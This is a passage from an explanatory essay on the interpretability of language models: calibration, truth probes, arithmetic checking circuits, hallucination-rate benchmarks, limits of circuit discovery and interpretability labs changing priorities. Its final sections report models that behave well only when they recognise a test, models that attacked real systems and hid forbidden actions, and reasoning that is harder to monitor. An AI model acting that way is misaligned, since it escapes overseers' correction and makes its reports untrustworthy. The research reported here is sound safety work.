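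The most serious difficulty, which Beckmann and Queloz raise themselves, is that success at one task is a much weaker sign of ability at related tasks in a language model than in a person. In a person it is usually a good sign, because the same understanding supports all the tasks. A language model uses what they call a "motley mix" of many mechanisms at once, and these vary greatly in quality.

A second paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), responds by redefining "understanding". On this account, a model understands something if it has sound circuits for it, it uses them reliably in the right cases, and those circuits control its output. By this standard, de Varda's measurements are evidence about whether a model uses its arithmetic circuit on a particular sum, but not about whether the circuit is sound.

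Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people can't avoid the question of understanding. For example, a doctor asking a model about an unusual case can't rely on the model's 95% score on a medical test alone. Shortcuts could produce that score, and the doctor can't tell which past cases are similar enough to count without already knowing the disease. The doctor needs to know whether the model's answer depends on the causes of the disease or only on superficial cues. In their view, anyone who draws this distinction is talking about understanding, whatever word they use.

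The argument shows that the doctor needs the distinction, but not that "understanding" is the best name for it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg draw a similar distinction and recommend avoiding the word, because they think asking whether a network understands leads to confusion. Whether it has a causal world model is at least a question that experiments can answer. The two sides could agree on the results of every experiment in this dispute and still disagree about whether to use the word "understanding".

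Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more concerned with guarantees. He told Communications of the ACM that language models work when they work, and he favours combining them with programs that check their answers. Google's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and a separate program rejects every attempt that contains an error. A proof that passes is correct even if the model found it by a shortcut, but the doctor with the unusual case has no such program to check the answer.

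## Can a model tell that its answer is correct?

A doctor who can't check a model's answer could still make good use of it if the model reliably estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The model could do this only if something inside it differed between right and wrong answers, and if it based its estimate on that difference.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each. If 80 of them are correct, the model is calibrated at that level, and if only 60 are correct, it is overconfident. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this over whole tests by sorting a model's predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and averaging the gaps:

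$$\text{calibration error}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\big|\text{average confidence}_b-\text{share correct}_b\big|$$

The Anthropic team studied models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. The letters matter because a model answering an open question about the first US president has to divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions, whereas "(B)" covers all of them. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

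Good calibration in a base model isn't very surprising, since the training loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Later training on human preferences doesn't have this property, and models trained this way looked miscalibrated. Dividing all their logits by a suitable number before softmax largely corrected the miscalibration on several tests.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right is perfectly calibrated if it reports 60% confidence every time. Researchers also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

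Kadavath and colleagues had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability the largest model assigned to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, though models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Judgements improved when the prompt also showed other answers the model had written to the same question.

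The team also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A predictor trained only on trivia also worked to some extent on maths and programming questions, but the probabilities it gave there were poorly calibrated. It may partly have learned which questions are hard for any model. In a test of two models with similar ability but different training text, each predicted its own success only somewhat better than the other's.

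### Features for familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. When they asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. But when they removed the chat format and gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". A base model would also name a sport, because a sentence like that nearly always continues with one.

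In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

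The researchers then changed these features in the original model. Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin prompt made it name seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues note that Ferrando and others had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and that these features affected whether a model judged that it could answer.

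These features can respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer, as it had when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have switched off the default refusal, although the model couldn't reliably name a paper of his.

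### A direction for truth

A signal for truth would be more useful than one for familiarity. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that particular patterns of numbers in models' activity, called directions, separate true statements from false ones. Probes that used such a direction also worked on sets of statements they hadn't been trained on, including negated ones.

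Levinstein and Herrmann object that a probe may track something that only correlates with truth. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, but "Paris" and "France" also often appear together. A probe that detected only this association would correctly accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is in Japan", but it would be wrong about both sentences if they included the word "not".

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in early layers. Probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they consistently labelled true statements false and false statements true. Levinstein and Herrmann had observed similar failures on negation. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, presumably because the model had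 by then combined the "not" with the rest of the sentence. Some earlier failures may therefore come from probing the wrong layer.

Another reply is to test how well a classifier does without the model's activity. *How High Is 0.6?* trained one using only short runs of words from the same statements. On most of the truth datasets, the classifier did little better than chance, so the original probes can't have relied on wording alone.

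In one less reassuring comparison, the probe published for Llama 2 13B behaved much like a classifier that used only the words in each statement. The classifier was trained on statements like "sixty is larger than fifty" and was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, which makes sense because a pair of numbers that makes one kind true makes the other false. On the same test, the probe was right only 7% of the time for Llama 2 13B and 55% of the time for Llama 2 70B.

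These replies deal with negation and wording, but a probe could pass both tests and still track what people usually say rather than what is true, much like the truth signal in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language. A probe that tracks truth and one that tracks common belief would give different results only where a common belief is false, so popular misconceptions would be a better test than the locations of cities.

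### Do truth probes work on new subjects?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that models represent truth along unrelated directions in different domains. If a model had one general signal for truth, a probe trained on geography should also work on medicine. The paper reports that probes generally failed on new tasks, although they carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions.

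Other results are more favourable. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on simple factual statements generally classified answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, better than probes trained on MMLU questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model says something false to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

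A probe trained on one subject can fail on another even when a probe trained on both succeeds. For example, true statements about geography might raise the first and second numbers in the residual stream, while true statements about medicine raise the first and third. A probe trained on geography might rely mostly on the second number and fail on medicine, although the first would have worked for both. Training on both subjects would favour the first number. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites Bürger and others for the point that poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction. A shared direction is less helpful for a question from an unfamiliar field, because finding it may require labelled examples from many fields.

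Further training can also change how a model represents truth. Probes carried over between the five types of truth and sycophantic lying much better in base models than in chat models. Post-training seems to have moved the pattern for sycophantic lying away from those for the five types of truth.

*Rift* (2026) has the cleanest transfer result, but it is one of the least informative about mistakes. It trained each probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B on honest answers and lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and each probe perfectly separated honest answers from lies on the other two. Each subject had only 12 facts. The false answers were also lies rather than errors, so the probes may have detected lying, which wouldn't help identify wrong answers that show no sign of it.

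None of these transfer tests can show that a model uses the signal when it chooses an answer. Orgad and others found cases where it apparently doesn't, in which probes could identify the right answer even though the model stated a wrong one. Because a probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, it may detect information in a form that the model's later layers don't use.

### Sums that models compute but don't check

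*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traces one reason why a model may fail to use what it has computed in arithmetic. The study gave four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for maths, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini) short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and had them judge whether each was valid. All the problems added two single digits to make a number from 10 to 19.

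When only one of the two numbers was wrong, the models did fairly well. They judged both the flawed solution and its correct counterpart properly in about 60% of pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 99% for the maths version. But they mostly did this without checking the sum:

| Solution | Do the two results match? | Qwen2.5-1.5B's typical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples | Yes | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | No | Invalid |
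| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | No | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | Yes | Valid, which is wrong |

When the same error appeared in both places, Qwen's accuracy fell to about 12%, and the other models also had great difficulty.

The researchers used a form of attribution patching to find the connections behind these verdicts. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce each model's behaviour almost exactly on a given type of sentence. These connections involved attention heads in the lower and middle layers that the researchers call consistency heads. One of them, in layer 12 of Qwen, attended strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum if the two were the same and weakly if they differed.

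To test whether these heads control the verdict, the team took prompts with the same error in both places and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity from prompts where only the sum was wrong. Qwen then detected far more of the errors. The team also patched six other heads for comparison.

All four models could do the sums, completing "5 + 8 =" correctly every time. However, a probe could read the correct result only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads in the middle layers had made their comparison, so the check could not use it.

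Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to supply the correct digit at an earlier layer. Qwen reads 16 as two tokens, "1" and "6". At the position of the "1", the model predicts the next digit, so its layer 22 activity at that position presumably contains the correct digit, 3. The researchers added this activity to layer 1 at the next position, where the prompt had "6". Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points and did not fall markedly on prompts where only the sum was wrong. The method resembles the back-patching that Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions.

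The experiment covers only small models giving immediate verdicts on very easy sums. A model that first writes out its own calculation can check the solution against it. The method also doesn't guarantee that the circuits it finds are complete, so the models may have other ways of checking.

### How often models guess

Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that evaluates AI models, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

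$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it didn't get right. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

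A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. The test also reports the percentage of right answers and a net score, which is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. From these figures, one can work out approximately what happens on 100 questions:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
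|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. It still gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it got more questions right. Argon gave the fewest wrong answers but got only about half of the questions right.

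Frequent guessing doesn't prove that a model lacks a signal for its own ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs one, answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

so it pays to answer only when $p$ is above 0.5. Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. Two equally well-calibrated models could therefore have very different hallucination rates if their training had rewarded guessing differently.

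When *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By September 2026, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy rose only modestly, so GPT-6 Astra must have declined to answer many questions where the older model guessed. The rate can also vary with the effort setting of a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

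## How much of a correct answer can be explained today?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for "Austin" was one of these successes.

The researchers picked the prompts themselves and decided what counted as satisfying, so this doesn't mean that they could explain a quarter of the model's correct answers. They call their published cases a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

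### What the graphs leave out

As a made-up example, suppose the Texas features add 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the error nodes add 2. The graph can show where the 3 came from but not where the 2 came from. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed and don't explain what produced them. In a task like choosing between Mary and John, those patterns are most of what a researcher would want to explain.

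Experiments on the original model fill only some of these gaps. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activity up to a chosen layer at the changed values. Up to that layer, the direct effects have to match the graph, so a match there isn't evidence that the graph is right. In later layers the effects can differ from the graph, either because a mechanism missing from the graph overwhelms them or because the model doesn't contain the chain of steps in the graph. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin".

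It is hard to say how much the learned features miss. Researchers often insert a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction into the model and report how much of its performance survives:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activity replaced by zeros. If the model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 10 with zeros and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the share is 94%. The remaining 6% can still be a large gap, because bringing a model's loss down from 2.5 to 2.0 can take an enormous amount of extra training.

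Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, therefore converted the damage into training compute. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually left a model no better at prediction than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is difficult because the right curve relating compute to loss is hard to find. The estimate is also two years old, but it is still a good reason to distrust percentages like 94%.

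### Circuits that depend on the examples

Circuits are easier to score than graphs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a common test for methods of finding them, *MIB*, with tasks that include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the Mary-and-John sentences. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers then keep different shares $k$ of the connections, from 0.1% to all of them, and measure how far the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit is from 1:

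$$\text{distance}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A perfect method would score 0. Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. The benchmark also tested how well methods could locate an intermediate result in a model's activity. On that test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own units.

A good score shows that a small part of the model can reproduce its behaviour on the test prompts, but that part may contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was to say what a particular box contains after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They looked for circuits with 5% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B:

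| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks, but it was largely two circuits joined together. This could not be seen from its faithfulness. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

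Researchers are unlikely to mix addition with boxes by accident, but prompts for a single task can also use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the number of items or the subject matter. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Counting each pair of variants once per model, they got these results:

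| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs worked in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models rely on different kinds of information in different parts of a list.

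When a circuit works in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other needs plus something extra. Even the pairs that failed in both directions typically shared about 62% of their connections, so each pair may have a common core with different additions rather than two separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues propose estimating which connections matter for each prompt, grouping prompts with similar patterns, and then finding a circuit for each group. The groups are hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, and researchers still have to test them.

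### Studying only the right answers

Researchers often discard a model's wrong answers before analyzing how it works. Nanda and colleagues kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, and Hochman and colleagues kept only prompts that their models answered correctly. Rai and colleagues gave each model only tasks on which it was reasonably accurate.

There are good reasons to do this. Researchers can't study how a model recalls Tim Duncan's sport if the model can't recall it. The usual faithfulness score also stops working, because it divides by how much more the full model favours the right answer than the ablated model does. If the full model hardly favours the right answer, that difference is close to zero, and a tiny change can make the score enormous.

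A study limited to correct answers can't show what separates them from wrong ones. Suppose a circuit is active for all of 100 correct answers and also for 95 of 100 wrong ones. The model may need the circuit, but something else must usually determine whether the answer is right.

Researchers had to compare correct answers with wrong ones to find that Llama's wrong sums didn't come from a shortage of arithmetic rules, and that a late first step may explain why some models fail to combine two facts. De Varda and colleagues' measure also avoids the problem with the faithfulness score, because it doesn't depend on the correct answer.

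The published attribution graphs also come mostly from the quarter of cases that researchers managed to understand, and these may have simpler mechanisms than the rest.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

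The researchers found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of the network's activity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about this second approach in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A researcher proposes an algorithm, perhaps with a step that identifies the state as Texas, and a mapping between that step and the model's activity. The explanation passes if changing the mapped activity changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. Under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can pass as an explanation of any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, an algorithm for the Mary-and-John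 task passed perfectly on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

One response is to allow only simple mappings. Most studies already use linear ones, which can contribute much less to the result themselves. But this restriction assumes that models store information in a linear form. If a model doesn't, the restriction will rule out the true explanation too, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

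An explanation should also predict what happens on new prompts and under new kinds of intervention. In their 2025 article on "dead salmon" findings, Méloux and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a quantity that researchers estimate from samples of a model's computation. Researchers would then have to ask whether any amount of such data could single out one explanation, a property that statisticians call identifiability. Méloux and colleagues cite a neuroscience study in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question.

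These constraints rule out some explanations but don't always leave just one. Sometimes that doesn't matter. The rules and the circles that researchers found in arithmetic describe largely the same process, although they first looked like rival accounts. And someone who only wants to change a model's answers can use either of two explanations that predict the same effects. The choice matters when explanations give different predictions for cases that nobody has tested yet, such as sums with longer numbers.

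### Proof as a stricter standard

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) require an explanation to support a mathematical guarantee. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove that a model was right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on every list proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the model can write a much shorter proof. For example, if the attention head always gives larger numbers enough extra weight, the proof can check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

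We can therefore judge an explanation by how short it makes the proof and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation omits, which weakens the guarantee. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on transformers from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

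The main obstacle is a large number of small, patternless deviations from the explanation. Suppose 1,000 of them can each move a logit by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.3, which rarely changes the answer. But unless a proof can rule out all of them pointing the same way, it has to allow for a total of 10, which may be more than the model's margin.

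The transformers in this study had one layer, one attention head and no MLP layers. Even tiny networks can be hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (2026) collects uninterpreted networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. A guarantee also requires an exact definition of the possible questions and their right answers, which is easy for lists of numbers but very difficult for questions in ordinary English.

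An explanation can be true without meeting this standard. Swapping Texas for California gives good evidence of how Claude 3.5 Haiku found "Austin", although nobody can turn that evidence into a proof of how often the model gets capitals right.

### From one token to a long proof

Most of the correct answers that researchers have traced are a single token, such as "Austin", "Mary" or "95", and the prompt usually fits on one line. Models now produce much longer correct work. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

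If each line has about ten tokens, which is only a guess, the shorter proof has about 760,000 tokens. An attribution graph explains one token at a time, so a researcher who needed an hour for each graph would take about 380 years of full-time work. The graphs would still leave out the failed attempts and any reasoning that came before the final text.

Explaining a Lean proof token by token would probably also leave out what matters most. Many of the tokens are there because Lean's grammar requires them. A mathematician would rather know how the model arrived at the main ideas, and even many explanations of single tokens might never show that.

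No published study seems to explain a long proof or program by tracing the computation that produced it. Bogdan and colleagues came closer than most by measuring which sentences of a solution mattered. Analyzing whole sentences makes long texts manageable but doesn't explain how the model produced each one. The problems they studied also had short, known answers.

Long answers are also hard to explain because each token may be a random draw from the model's probabilities, and a different early draw can lead to a different solution. When a model writes programs, runs them and reads the results, part of the computation takes place outside the network.

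### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. Models also compensate when parts of them are disabled, which makes ablations hard to interpret, and the errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing.

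The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and mostly measured how well they reconstructed a model's activity with few active features. It came to think this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a lower but still non-zero error meant. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were good, however, at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises a name.

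A footnote in the announcement gives the team's view of what is inside a model. Some structure is easy to recognise and accounts for the main features of the model's behaviour, but a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. Nearly all the successes have come from studying the easily recognised structure. If this is right, a researcher can correctly explain why a model says "Austin" and still be unable to explain much of its overall accuracy.

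The team now wants projects to start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and to test their progress on a concrete task. One example is work by Lindsey's group at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in the company's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the pattern by comparing one pair of prompts, without needing to understand the rest of the model.

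Anthropic also changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey attributes this partly to wanting results sooner and partly to the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The less of its reasoning a model writes down, the more its developers need to read its internal activity directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team helps investigate why.

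One of the newer methods, the natural language autoencoder, trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

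A researcher can learn from such a description what a model is representing, but not how the model computed it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a criticism of the new approach, argues that these autoencoders fail even as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description. Its broader complaint is that the incentives are wrong. Work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if it has to beat simple methods that ignore the internals, only the projects that score well will continue, whether or not they improve understanding.

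That is a risk for anyone who wants to know why answers are right, because the pattern that changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour doesn't explain how it does sums. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows the task to be a test of understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will change the answer. That is also a good test of an explanation for a correct answer, and it is harder to pass by accident than reconstructing the model's activity.

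Others reject the idea of choosing research by its expected usefulness. A reader of the announcement asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for before developing them. The DeepMind team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. Its members disagree about the right balance, and they say they can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment.

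A few days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for continuing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, on the grounds that researchers were finding simpler circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour more faithfully. Cammarata is even more optimistic, partly because he thinks neurons are readable without a second network. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and he wants AI agents to run many experiments on neurons and circuits.

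Agents could greatly reduce the 380 years of work that one proof might take, but the result would still be too long for a person to follow. A person or another model would have to summarise what the agents found, and researchers would then have to test whether the summary still predicts what the model being studied does.
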